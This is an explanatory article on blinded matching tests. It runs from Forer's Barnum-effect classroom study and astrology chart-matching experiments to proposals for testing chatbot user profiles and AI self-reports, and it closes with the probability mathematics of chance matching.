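# Blinded matching tests of AI self-reports and user profiles

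## What a matching test measures, and why asking whether a description fits is not enough

A blinded matching test checks whether a description carries information specific to the person or thing it describes. Judges receive the subjects and several descriptions without names, and try to pair them up. The experimenter compares the number of correct pairs with the number expected from guessing. If the judges do better than guessing, the descriptions discriminate, meaning that each fits its own subject better than it fits the others. Psychologists were using the method on personality sketches by the 1940s, and researchers later used it to test astrologers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied it, or similar methods, to what language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) write about themselves and their users.

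A self-report is what a model says about its own states, preferences or behaviour. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs automated interviews with its new models and has them rate their own sentiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a "mildly positive perception of its own circumstances" and ratings that hardly varied between interviews. The concern the model expressed most often was about the validity of these answers, and it often added that it might answer positively only because of its training. Anthropic uses the ratings to help assess the model's welfare, though *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) notes that the company's system cards also stress how far training pressures may shape such reports. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a growing number of academic studies that treat the numbers models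 give for their confidence or mood as measurements of internal states.

A user profile is a model's description of a user, inferred or stored from conversations or other traces. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) includes an example that a model wrote from one person's answers to a personality questionnaire. It describes the person as "likely pessimistic and prone to worry", easily disheartened, and inclined to overestimate the chance that things will go badly. Research psychologists are among those who rely on such inferences in 2026. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found that personality scores from language models predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, and encouraged wider use of the models in psychological assessment.

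Psychologists found long before chatbots existed that the obvious way to check a profile, showing it to the person and asking whether it fits, is flawed.

### Forer's classroom

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer, a psychologist at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles, describes a night-club graphologist who wanted to read his handwriting. The graphologist argued that the method must be scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could give a reading blindfolded and get the same agreement. He then tried roughly this with his introductory psychology class.

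The students had asked to take a personality test that Forer had mentioned in a lecture, and 39 of them filled it in. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat them two places apart, so that they wouldn't see that the sketches were identical. The sketch consisted of 13 statements, mostly taken from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated the test and the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), then marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

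Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, eighteen gave it a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of about 4.3. On average they accepted just over ten of the thirteen statements. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Twelve accepted even the least accepted statement, which was about having unrealistic aspirations. When Forer read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar on their sheet, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

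Forer deliberately made the sheets identical except for the name, so in a matching test with the names removed, nobody could return a sheet to its owner except by luck. The ratings still averaged 4.3 out of 5. So a high rating is compatible with a description that holds no information about which person it describes. Forer compared such descriptions to having two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and therefore useless for telling vertebrates apart. He argued that validation needed a variety of confirmed predictions that differ from one client to the next.

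In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research that followed, Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out that people accept many of these statements because the statements do fit and because readers have nothing to compare them with. They disagree with Forer, who put the result down to gullibility. The effect is named after the showman P. T. Barnum, whose formula was to have a little something for everybody. A Barnum statement feels personal but is true of most people. Some are vague, some are double-headed (you are cheerful, but you get depressed at times), and some describe the reader's whole group, as when a student is told that studying is not always easy. People are more likely to accept a sketch if it flatters them or if they are told it is specifically about them.

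Dickson and Kelly describe two experiments that asked students whether a description was specific to them. In 1977, Greene asked students whether a general sketch described them as unique persons, and they replied that it was accurate but not unique to them. In 1984, Harris and Greene had students rate the accuracy and individuality of three kinds of feedback: stock Barnum text, results from a real personality inventory, and those same results reversed. The students rated the Barnum text as less individual than the real results but more accurate, so anyone choosing between the two by rated accuracy would have picked the Barnum text.

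People can sometimes spot a generic description when an experimenter prompts them to look for one. But in other studies in the same review, readers judged a generic description to be truer of themselves than of people in general, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. A matching test avoids this dependence by giving the reader alternatives to compare.

The effect persists even though it is well known. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* describes a fake online test that psychology teachers gave to 2,269 undergraduates before their first course on psychological measurement. About 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

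### The chatbot version

In October 2024 it became popular online to ask ChatGPT to draw on all its past interactions with a user and name one thing the user might not know about himself or herself. Many people found the answers insightful. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, checked what such a reading was based on, which Forer's students could not do. ChatGPT at that time did not consult a user's old conversations, only a short list of stored notes that the user could read. Willison, a software developer, usually kept the feature off, so his list contained only a few facts: he programmed in Python, had a Mac, had some open-source projects, did some public speaking and consulting, and planned to set up a test version of a website.

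ChatGPT turned these notes into a paragraph praising Willison's consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity, and his natural ability to build tools "both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". Willison wrote that comparing the paragraph with the notes immediately dispelled the illusion. The praise was based only on his having mentioned some projects.

Unlike Forer's sheets, Willison's answer named a couple of his projects, among them a language-model tool for the terminal. Someone who knew his work could have matched the answer to him from those names alone, and in a careless matching test, that success would have counted as evidence for the insight about creativity. Willison acknowledged that people who had left the memory feature on for longer and asked more revealing questions might get a better-grounded answer.

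One developer's anecdote is weak evidence of how readers in general respond. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis at MIT, ran an experiment similar to Forer's, but with one of the predictions attributed to AI. The analysis covered 238 people. They gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. Each then received three predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly from astrology, from the personality test and from an AI model that had analysed the game. Lee had fixed the predictions in advance, so nothing the participants did affected them. In the thesis's examples, the three differ mainly in their opening wording (the AI version includes "the digital echo of your actions").

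Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors who would do better than average. The others read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Everyone rated the predictions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating, all three supposed sources together | Favourable predictions | Unfavourable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalised | 5.18 | 3.70 |
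| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

After adjusting for differences between participants, Lee estimated that good news raised perceived validity by 36% and perceived personalisation by 42%. The second figure matters more here because neither version was personalised, so the whole gap in how personal the predictions felt came from whether they were pleasant. Participants also rated predictions labelled as astrology about two-thirds of a point less valid than those labelled as AI, while those labelled as personality-based did as well as the AI ones.

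*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), a preprint from the same experiment, concludes that people found the fictitious AI predictions "highly believable". That is fair for the favourable predictions, but the unfavourable ones averaged below the middle of the scale. No one in the experiment received a genuine prediction, so the results don't show how much higher one would have scored.

Self-reports are harder to check this way, because there is no client to ask and the model would be judging its own description. Anthropic reports the consistency of its models' answers, but consistency does not show that a description fits one model in particular. Forer's 39 sheets were identical, and a stock answer fixed by training would be the same in every interview. Models' reports are also not always consistent: *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change of framing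 alone could shift them, and recommends scepticism towards claims such as "our AI reports being content".

### The basic procedure

Skepticality's *Forer effect* quotes a remedy from the psychologist Barry Beyerstein. A character reader writes sketches of many clients, labelled with codes instead of names, and each client reads them all and picks the one that fits best. If the sketches contain enough detail specific to each person, clients should pick their own more often than chance would predict. Clients still judge for themselves, but simply agreeing with a description no longer counts as success.

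The same steps serve for AI output:

1. Collect descriptions of several subjects, all produced in the same way. For user profiles the subjects are people. For self-reports they may be different models, or one model in different states.
2. Remove identities. Names go, and so does anything else that would give the owner away without the information under test, such as Willison's project names. The general word for such cues is leakage.
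3. Add decoys. In each trial the judge sees the target, which is the true answer, among false alternatives. The other subjects' descriptions usually serve.
4. Have blind judges choose. They must not know which answer is right, but they do need some separate knowledge of the subject. A user has a lifetime of it. A judge of self-reports might work from records of what each model did when it had a choice of tasks.
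5. Compare the number of correct choices with the chance level, the score to expect from judges who know nothing relevant.

Suppose four users, Ana, Bo, Carla and Deniz, have all talked to the same two chatbots for some months. The first chatbot writes a warm paragraph about each of them. It describes Ana as curious and holding herself to high standards, and Bo as balancing practicality with imagination. Carla's and Deniz's paragraphs are much the same. All four users rate their own paragraph 4 or 5 out of 5. The experimenter then removes the names, gives everyone all four paragraphs, and asks them to pick their own. Carla picks correctly, but Ana picks Bo's, Bo picks Carla's, and Deniz picks Ana's. They get one right out of four, which is the average for random guessing.

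The second chatbot is blunter:

| Subject | Profile |
|---|---|
| Ana | Puts off decisions by asking for one more option |
| Bo | Starts projects late at night and seldom finishes them |
| Carla | Apologises before asking for anything, however small |
| Deniz | Takes criticism well from strangers and badly from family |

The second chatbot's profiles get lower ratings. Bo is annoyed and gives his a 2, and Deniz thinks hers is unfair. But when the names are removed, Ana, Bo and Carla all pick their own profiles, and only Deniz picks the wrong one, Ana's. That gives the second chatbot three correct matches, compared with one for the first. Four people are far too few to show that the difference is real, because people guessing blindly will occasionally get three right. A real test would need many more choices.

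### True, specific, and known how?

People who ask whether a description is "accurate" often fail to separate three questions: whether it is true, whether it is specific to its subject, and how its author came to know it. A matching test directly measures only specificity.

A description can be true without being specific. Forer's line about self-criticism may well have been true of all 38 students who accepted it. The same may also be true of reports on models. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as having a "stable and mildly positive perception of its own circumstances", and that September it described Mythos 5.1 almost identically. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *Fable and Mythos* that Anthropic had called the earlier Mythos 5 "broadly psychologically settled", the same phrase it had used for Opus 4.8. These are Anthropic's summaries, not the models' own words,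 and the models may really be alike in this respect. If so, the summaries are correct, but a judge couldn't use them to tell the models apart.

A false statement can also lead to a correct match. Suppose the second chatbot had written that Bo is a nurse, because he once asked it several questions about night shifts on behalf of his sister. Bo would immediately recognize the profile as his, even though he is not a nurse.

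How the author came to know is the easiest of these questions to overlook, because the answer doesn't affect the score. PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* reports on models that seemed good at working out people's Myers-Briggs type, one of sixteen in a popular personality scheme, from their online posts. This was largely because the users had mentioned their type in the posts, and performance dropped sharply once the researchers masked those mentions. The original answers could be both true and specific even when the models had only repeated what users said about themselves.

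The source of a model's knowledge matters most for self-reports. A model that correctly says it prefers debugging to writing poems might have learned this from text about itself in its training data or noticed it in its own earlier replies. It might instead have privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an equally informed outsider lacks. The judge scores one point for a correct match in each case.

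## What earlier matching tests found: personality sketches, therapy records and astrology

### Handwriting and voices in the 1930s

Psychologists took up matching after an earlier way of testing graphology, the reading of character from handwriting, had produced little evidence for it. In 1919, Hull and Montgomery searched graphology books for claims that the books broadly agreed on and that could be checked with a ruler. According to these books, ambitious people write in lines that slope upwards, bashful people make narrow m's and n's, and forceful people cross their t's heavily. Hull and Montgomery tested six such traits in 17 people and found that the correlations between the traits and the handwriting were very low or negative. Bois (1936), in *Graphic Signs of Introversion-Extraversion*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University, complains that this study became academics' standard reply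 to anyone who defended graphology.

Graphologists could reply that they don't interpret a single stroke, such as the bar of a t, by itself. The graphologist Robert Saudek held that one feature might be quite innocent and that only several groups of features together justified a diagnosis. A matching test can check this claim, unlike a correlation between one stroke and one trait, because the judge compares a whole description with a whole person and the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance which parts matter.

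*Studies in expressive movement* (Allport and Vernon, 1933) included a chapter by Edwin Powers on matching personality sketches with handwriting. Bois outlines the procedure, which another investigator, Bobertag, also used. Professional graphologists wrote a sketch of each person from a handwriting sample. Judges who knew the writers then tried to identify the person each sketch described, and the experimenter compared their correct answers with chance. Both investigators got above-chance results, which Bois called "most satisfactory". *Judging Personality from Voice* (Allport and Cantril, 1934) examined speech instead of handwriting. The same year, Chapman published a table of probabilities for correct matchings, and *The evaluation of the matching method* (1936) recommended the table for studies with few judges and few correct matches.

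Bois was still unimpressed by the method. He argued that it could show graphology had some validity, but that the time for that was past and psychologists now needed to know whether handwriting could measure a definite trait. He preferred an experiment by June Downey, who studied the handwriting of 23 people and picked out those she expected to rank at the top or bottom on various personality tests. If she had been guessing, her picks would have had an average rank of about 12. The people she picked as introverts averaged 4.1 and those she picked as submissive averaged 7.7, but her extraverts averaged 11.0 and her dominant people 12.4. She seems to have detected something about introversion and submissiveness but little or nothing about their opposites, a difference that a matching test on whole sketches would have hidden in a single score.

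An older German experiment showed how much can depend on the number of subjects. Georg Meyer recorded the pen pressure of three people as they wrote. Their curves differed, and he concluded that every person has a characteristic curve. Schneickert then took two curves from each of 1,000 people, some time apart, and found it impossible to pair them up. He wrote that the task is easy with three subjects but hardly possible with a thousand. Meyer's three writers were too few to support his conclusion about everyone.

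King and Koehler, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, cite Allport and Vernon as early scientific support for graphology but judge the evidence for its validity to be weak. The 1930s matchings may still have succeeded by more than chance. A graphologist might guess a writer's age or schooling from the script and include it in the sketch, and a judge who knew the writers could use that detail to pick the right person, even if the sketch showed no insight into character.

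### Six patients in a prison therapy group

Matching tests suit any record that is too individual to score on a common scale. One example is the repertory grid, produced in an interview where people describe others in their lives using contrasts they choose themselves, such as "keeps his word" against "lets you down". Two patients' grids may have no contrast in common, so a researcher can't simply compare the numbers in them.

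Evans, Hughes and Houston (2002) tested whether the two therapists of a prison therapy group could recognise their patients from such grids. Each of the six patients completed one grid before therapy and another after it, and the researchers turned every grid into a two-dimensional plot. The therapists then tried to match the plots to the patients. *Scores from matching things* (Evans, 2022) gives the results. Each therapist matched four of the six pre-therapy plots correctly. With the post-therapy plots, one therapist got all six right and the other got three.

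Someone guessing would get one right on average, and would get four or more only about 2% of the time. Getting three or more is less impressive, because guessing would achieve it about 8% of the time. The therapists evidently could recognise most of their patients, which is a good result from so few people, but it is harder to say what they recognised. The patients had supplied their own contrasts, and a therapist who has seen someone for months may recognise a favourite phrase on the plot. The plot's layout, which is supposed to capture how the patient sees other people, might then have contributed little. The post-therapy scores don't show that therapy made the grids easier or harder to recognise, because one therapist's score improved and the other's got worse.

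### Carlson asks the astrologers first

Some of the most carefully argued matching tests are tests of astrology. Astrologers claim that a natal chart, a map of the sky at the time and place of a person's birth, reveals that person's character. If it does, they should be able to match charts to people.

Carlson, a physicist in Berkeley, set out to design a test of astrology that both scientists and astrologers would accept. He described it in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), the preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 1985. He recruited three advisers through the National Council for Geocosmic Research, an astrological organisation. They helped him word the claim under test and chose the California Personality Inventory (CPI) as the personality test closest to what they thought astrologers could discern. The CPI has 480 true-or-false questions and produces a graph of scores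 on 18 scales. The advisers also recommended about 90 astrologers, of whom 28 agreed to take part.

Each of the two tasks offered three choices, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In one, volunteers tried to pick the description that an astrologer had written from the volunteer's chart. In the other, astrologers received a chart and tried to pick its owner's CPI profile. The advisers predicted at least 50% correct on both. Before looking at any data, Carlson decided that a result would count in favour of astrology only if it was at least 2.5 standard deviations from chance, and against it only if it was at least that far from the astrologers' prediction. Another physicist, Richard Muller, kept the list linking names to code numbers.

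Carlson worried that volunteers who knew the traits associated with their star sign might choose a description that matched them. So he paired each volunteer with a control of the same sign, born at least three years earlier or later, who chose among the same three descriptions, none of which was the control's own. He also had volunteers and controls choose among CPI profiles, to see whether people could recognise themselves in one.

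| Who chose | Among what | Correct first choices |
|---|---|---|
| 83 volunteers | Three astrologers' descriptions, one of them their own | 28 (34%) |
| 94 controls | The same kind of set, with none their own | 42 (45%) |
| 56 volunteers | Three CPI profiles, one of them their own | 25 (45%) |
| 50 controls | The same kind of set, with none their own | 21 (42%) |
| Astrologers, for 116 charts | Three CPI profiles, one of them the chart owner's | 40 (34%) |

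A control's choice counted as correct if it was the paired volunteer's description. The controls chose correctly more often than the volunteers did, at 2.34 standard deviations above chance. Carlson attributed this to luck, since no astrological effect could help people choose a description of somebody else.

Volunteers also failed to recognise their own CPI profiles, doing about as well as controls did at finding someone else's. The CPI task was a positive control, a condition in which the information is known to be there. Perhaps the volunteers couldn't read the graphs, or perhaps they didn't know themselves well enough. Carlson therefore refused to count their failure to recognise the astrologers' descriptions as evidence against astrology. He also asked Harrison Gough, the psychologist who wrote the CPI, to search the literature for any experiment in which people had recognised accurate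 descriptions of themselves, and Gough found none.

The astrologers chose correctly 40 times out of 116. Guessing would give about 39, and their advisers had predicted at least 58. The astrologers were no more accurate when they rated the fit highly. Based on these results, Carlson wrote that he could now argue "a surprisingly strong case against natal astrology".

### Rereading Carlson's numbers

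McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, thought Carlson's conclusion was premature. The volunteers couldn't match CPI profiles to themselves, a task that didn't involve astrology, and the astrologers might have failed for the same reason. This is a fair point, though the two groups weren't equally prepared. Carlson had invited astrologers who were familiar with the CPI and sent them a booklet on interpreting it, while the volunteers had only a summary of what high and low scores mean.

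Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, went further and found a positive result in the same data. The astrologers had also named a second choice, which was right 46 times. The correct profile was therefore among their top two for 86 of the 116 charts, against about 77 expected by chance. A result at least that good would occur by chance 5.4% of the time. Ertel was entitled to raise the question because Carlson had planned to look at the top two choices together, but then dealt with the matter in a few lines about third choices.

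But all of the excess comes from second choices. An astrologer who got a little real information from a chart should put the right profile first most often, second less often, and third least. These astrologers put it first at almost exactly the guessing rate. The 5.4% result also misses the conventional 5% significance threshold, which is much more lenient than the one Carlson set in advance.

Ertel also analysed the ratings from 1 to 10 that the astrologers gave each profile for its fit to the chart. By his figures, profiles rated from 1 to 3 were the right ones 24% of the time, and those rated from 5 to 8 were right 39% of the time. The overall correlation was weak (p = 0.037, one-sided). Only five of the 19 profiles rated 9 or 10 were right, though 19 is too few to count for much. Ertel calls the ratings a replication of the choices, but both came from the same astrologers looking at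 the same profiles, and an astrologer who thought a profile fitted the chart would naturally rate and rank it highly. If the rankings came out well by chance, the ratings probably would have too.

The writer Ken McRitchie takes the reanalysis as support for astrology. In *Support for astrology from the 1985 Carlson double-blind study*, McRitchie (2010) accuses Carlson of using an unfairly skewed design, rejecting unexpected results and ignoring his own criteria. He calls the two probabilities "extraordinary results" in his article *Support for astrology from Carlson experiment*. Ertel was more cautious, finding the numbers insufficient to verify astrology and acknowledging many negative results elsewhere.

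Ertel's better argument is that a failure to beat chance does not rule out a small effect. The astrologers' score of 34% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 43%. Carlson had good grounds for rejecting the 50% rate that the advisers had predicted, but not for ruling out a rate of 38%, so his statement that the predicted connection "did not exist" was too strong.

Ertel also complained that Carlson had drawn the decoys at random, so that some sets contained three similar profiles. The astrologer Teresa Hamilton withdrew after noticing this, and later said that Carlson had followed none of her suggestions. Similar decoys do make a test harder, and Carlson could have avoided the problem by checking the sets before he posted them.

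Wyman and Vyse (2008), in *Science versus the Stars*, ran a smaller version of the volunteers' task in which the positive control worked. They gave 52 college students one real and one bogus personality summary, both based on a standard questionnaire. The students picked the real one more often than chance, but they couldn't do so with computer-written astrological summaries. They gave both kinds of summary the generous accuracy ratings typical of the Barnum effect.

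Robert Currey, who writes in defence of astrology, objected that the questionnaire summary repeated what the students had said about themselves. Someone who ticks "confident at parties" will recognise a summary that calls them outgoing. He also pointed out that the astrological summary was longer, with 29 statements against five dimensions, and that no astrologer had helped to prepare it. The objection about repetition is sound and applies equally to the AI models that found users' Myers-Briggs types stated in their posts. The students' success shows that they understood the task and took it seriously, which Carlson could not show about his volunteers. But they might not have recognised an accurate description from another source.

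Some tests of this kind have come out against astrology, but *Self Selection of Astrologically Derived Personality* reports results in its favour and concludes that astrology can generate unique descriptions that people select as their own.

### Letting the astrologers choose the evidence

Many astrologers doubt the value of personality tests. In one experiment described in *The Astrotest*, astrologers tried to tell extraverts from introverts by their charts and were right 50.2% of the time. Afterwards they argued that an extreme questionnaire score did not give them enough information about the people. McGrew and McFall addressed this complaint by asking astrologers what they would need to know.

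The Indiana Federation of Astrologers was reluctant at first, but it cooperated fully after a numerologist friend vouched for McGrew and the federation cast his horoscope to check that he was sincere. Its members drew up 61 questions on topics including hobbies, religious beliefs, the dates of family deaths, health problems, pet peeves and favourite colours. They asked for photographs to determine "astrological body types", and for volunteers aged 30 or over because, they said, younger people haven't yet developed the mature personality that the horoscope reflects. The federation approved the final design as fair.

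McGrew and McFall recruited 23 people aged 30 or 31 through a newspaper advertisement for free vocational testing. They told the volunteers that they wanted birth times for a study of mothers' daily rhythms, so that the volunteers wouldn't describe themselves in astrological terms. The narrow age range kept astrologers from using the volunteers' photographs to guess who was born first. To check this, ten students tried to put the photographs in order of age. The median number of people they placed correctly was zero.

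The federation nominated six astrologers of superior ability, all of whom had practised professionally. Each had to match 23 birth charts to 23 files. Guessing gives one correct match on average, and an astrologer needed four to beat chance convincingly. The six got between zero and three, with a median of one. A graduate student in clinical psychology, who was not an astrologer, got three.

The astrologers' average confidence in their matches was 73.5%, and the more confident ones were no more accurate. Any two astrologers agreed on an average of 1.4 of the 23 charts, about as many as if both had guessed. McGrew and McFall found this "particularly troubling", because it meant that astrologers could confidently match one horoscope to about six different people. In their view, a chart contains hundreds of often contradictory indications, and each astrologer decides which to emphasise.

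When McGrew presented the results to the federation, members at the meeting split into groups and tried the task on sets of five, but they also failed. The federation's secretary later wrote that the correct answers had often contained the attributes the astrologers were looking for, but in a different position in the chart. The secretary also thought it had been a big mistake to agree to "young subjects", although the astrologers themselves had requested the age limit.

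Unlike Wyman and Vyse, McGrew and McFall had no positive control, so nobody showed that a judge could use these files to match the volunteers to something known to describe them. But the astrologers had specified what the files should contain, so they could not easily blame the files for the result.

### 152 astrologers and twelve strangers

Six judges is a small sample. Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, put a similar test online and analysed the answers of 152 astrologers. They designed it with six astrologers after other astrologers had criticised their earlier study for looking only at star signs. In each of twelve questions, astrologers saw roughly 50 pieces of information about a real person, including the person's account of their own personality, childhood and luck, and then picked that person's chart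 from a set of five. The first astrologer to get at least 11 right would win $1,000.

Greenberg and Ferretti counted people as astrologers only if they had some experience and predicted, after reading how the test worked, that they would beat chance. These astrologers got an average of 2.49 out of 12 right, compared with 2.4 expected from guessing, and none got more than five.

| Self-described experience | Astrologers | Predicted score before | Believed score after | Actual score |
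|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 52 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Experienced amateur | 47 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Between amateur and expert | 38 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Expert, but not world-class | 10 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| World-class expert | 5 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

After the test, the five self-described world-class experts still believed they had got ten right, but they had got about two. They gave the same answer as each other 28% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% for the other groups and the 20% that guessing would produce. People who had never read a chart before agreed 20.5% of the time.

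*Why you can't test astrology using blind chart matches, Part II*, from the astrologer's newsletter See By Starlight, objects to a challenge that offered a $1,000 prize and allowed an hour or two for twelve trials, when many astrologers spend that long on a single chart. It also argues that a few sentences can't convey a person, that charts resemble one another as people do, and that a right-or-wrong score is too crude for something as complicated as personality.

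The complaint that the descriptions were too thin doesn't apply to this test, which supplied far more than a few sentences. The complaint that participants had too little time is more reasonable, but most of them said they had done well just after working at that speed. McGrew and McFall's astrologers, who mailed in their answers, did no better.

See By Starlight illustrates how haste can spoil a reading with a hypothetical reader who decodes a clue to one of five pictures. The clue is "small mammal with pointed ears", and the answer is a cat. A hurried reader who misses "small" can't tell the cat from a tiger, but has still eliminated the other three pictures. Guessing between the two would be right half the time instead of a fifth, so partial information raises the score even when it doesn't settle the answer.

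Similarity between charts would not explain the low agreement either. If two of the five charts fitted a person equally well, competent astrologers would divide their answers between those two, and any two astrologers would agree about half the time. The actual rate was barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Greenberg and Ferretti had also made sure that the charts in each set had birthdays more than three weeks apart and different sun and moon signs. They used the same birth year for all five so that nobody could identify the right chart from the person's age.

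A forced choice is crude because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild guess, which is why McRitchie prefers rankings and ratings. Collecting more answers makes up for much of this, and the 152 astrologers gave more than 1,800. Greenberg and Ferretti calculate that an average of 23% correct would have been enough to tell the group apart from guessers. The astrologers averaged just under 21%.

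One result did favour the astrologers. At someone's request, Greenberg and Ferretti later analysed separately 17 participants whom they could confirm were professionals. These averaged 3.29 correct, or 27%, and a standard test gives a 0.3% probability of doing that well by chance. Greenberg and Ferretti acknowledge that this is the study's best evidence for astrology, but they advise caution because they ran the analysis after seeing the data, and anyone who looks at enough subgroups will find one that did well. The six professionals with stronger credentials, such as having written a book on astrology, scored lower, averaging 2.83.

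Greenberg and Ferretti add that on each of three of the twelve questions, eight of the 17 professionals (47%) chose the right chart. Those three questions produced 24 of the group's roughly 56 correct answers. On the other nine, the professionals were right about 21% of the time, close to guessing. Removing any group's best questions will lower its average on the rest, so this doesn't prove that the professionals had no skill, but it does show that much of their score came from three of the people being matched. If professionals share some habits of interpretation, and those habits happened to favor the right chart for these three people, all 17 would be more likely to answer those questions correctly. The standard test treats them as 17 separate pieces of evidence. Greenberg and Ferretti recommend that the next study use only verified professionals and many more than twelve people to be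 matched.

### Agreeing on the terms beforehand

Astrologers had a say in all three of the larger tests, which was useful even though it didn't persuade them to accept the results. McGrew and McFall could answer the complaint about personality tests because the federation had written its own questionnaire. The federation had also approved the final design, so it was easy to see which later objections were new. A researcher testing a chatbot's user profiles could likewise ask the developer what the judges should know about each user, and have the developer approve the materials before anyone sees a score. The researcher would still need to check the developer's requests for leakage, as McGrew and McFall did with the photographs.

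It also helps to get a predicted score in writing before the test. Otherwise, an astrologer who scores at chance can say the effect is small, which no test of ordinary size can rule out. Carlson's advisers had predicted at least 50%, so his 116 charts were enough to show they were wrong. Researchers testing a chatbot could ask users who rated their own profile five out of five how often they expect to pick it out from four others.

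The experimenter should also count how often judges agree with each other, which is possible even when nobody knows which description is the true one. Judges who work from the same information by the same method ought to agree more often than guessers do, but the astrologers hardly did. Agreement doesn't show that judges are right, since judges who share a stereotype will agree on a wrong answer.

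## Choosing a format and working out what guessing would score

An experimenter with ten users and ten profiles can present them to a judge in three ways. In one-to-one pairing, the judge sees all the users and profiles at once and matches each profile to a different user. In a pick-one test, the judge sees one user and several profiles, and chooses that user's profile. In a yes-or-no test, the judge sees one user and one profile and says whether they go together.

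One-to-one pairing gets the most information from a few subjects whom the judge already knows, like the six patients in the prison therapy group. But the answers depend on each other, because a judge who gives Ana's profile to Bo can no longer give it to Ana. A pick-one test avoids this if every trial has a new subject, so it suits user profiles, where new subjects are easy to find. A yes-or-no test suits questions with no natural set of alternatives, such as whether an experimenter has just altered a model's internal state. It also suits tests of a tool that people will use to make yes-or-no decisions. But a judge who says yes to nearly everything will accept nearly all the true pairs, much as Forer's students accepted their sketches. The experimenter therefore has to include false pairs and count the yeses to those too.

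### Letters and envelopes

Mathematicians have studied one-to-one guessing since the early 18th century, when Pierre Rémond de Montmort analysed a card game. According to *A generalised matching distribution for the problem of coincidences* (O'Neill, 2021), a dealer turned over thirteen shuffled cards of one suit, took the stakes if no card's rank matched its position, and otherwise paid the players. Random's *The Matching Problem*, part of an online probability course, uses the example of a secretary who puts n letters into n addressed envelopes at random.

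If n letters are put into n envelopes at random, one per envelope, each letter has a 1/n chance of landing in its own envelope, so the average number of correct letters is n × 1/n = 1. The placements aren't independent, but the averages still add. Someone guessing therefore gets one right on average, however many subjects there are. Nobody can get exactly n − 1 right, because if all the other letters are in their own envelopes, the last one must be too.

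To find the probability of any other score, we first count the arrangements in which no letter is right. There are n! arrangements in total. For each of the n letters, we subtract the (n − 1)! arrangements in which that letter is right. This subtracts twice any arrangement with two letters right, so we add back (n − 2)! for each pair of letters, then subtract (n − 3)! for each group of three, and continue alternating up to the group of all n letters. For four letters the count is 24 − 24 + 12 − 4 + 1 = 9.

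For exactly r correct, choose which r letters are right and then arrange the other n − r so that none of them is. With four letters and two correct, there are six ways to choose the two and one way to get the others wrong, which makes 6 arrangements out of 24, or 25%. In general:

P(r correct) = (1/r!) × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/(n − r)!)

As n grows, the second bracket approaches 1/e, about 0.368, and the probabilities converge very quickly to those of a Poisson distribution with mean 1. DasGupta (2005), in *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem*, gives an upper bound of 2ⁿ/(n + 1)! on the total discrepancy. For ten subjects, this bound is less than 0.00003.

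| Correct pairs | 4 subjects | 5 subjects | 10 subjects | Very many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 36.7% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 37.5% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 | impossible | 8.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 4.2% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The bottom row gives a convenient rule that the probability of getting four or more right by luck is below 5%, however many subjects there are. *Scores from matching things* illustrates this by listing every possible arrangement of three, four and five objects. The probability is highest with four subjects, at 1/24. With five it is only 1/120, because a judge who gets four right must also get the fifth right.

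Three subjects are too few for a single matching test, since a guesser gets all three right one time in six. The experimenter can repeat the test with new sets of three and add up the scores. A guesser would get two sets entirely right only one time in 36. *Het matchen in de psychologie* (Spitz, 1953) includes a table of such total scores for up to 30 sets.

These probabilities apply to one judge who uses each description once. In the earlier example of four users and two chatbots, each user chose separately, and the second chatbot scored three out of four. A single judge pairing all four could never get that score. The users could because Deniz was free to pick Ana's profile even though Ana had picked it too. If the four users guess independently, they still get one right on average, and they get three or more right about 5.1% of the time.

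### How much does the judge know?

A judge who reaches the four-correct threshold was probably not just guessing, but passing is a poor measure of how much the judge knew. O'Neill models this by assuming that the judge has a fixed chance, θ, of knowing each pair and guesses the rest. The average score is then 1 + nθ − θⁿ. With ten subjects and θ = 30%, the judge gets four right on average but still falls short of four about 41% of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence of ignorance.

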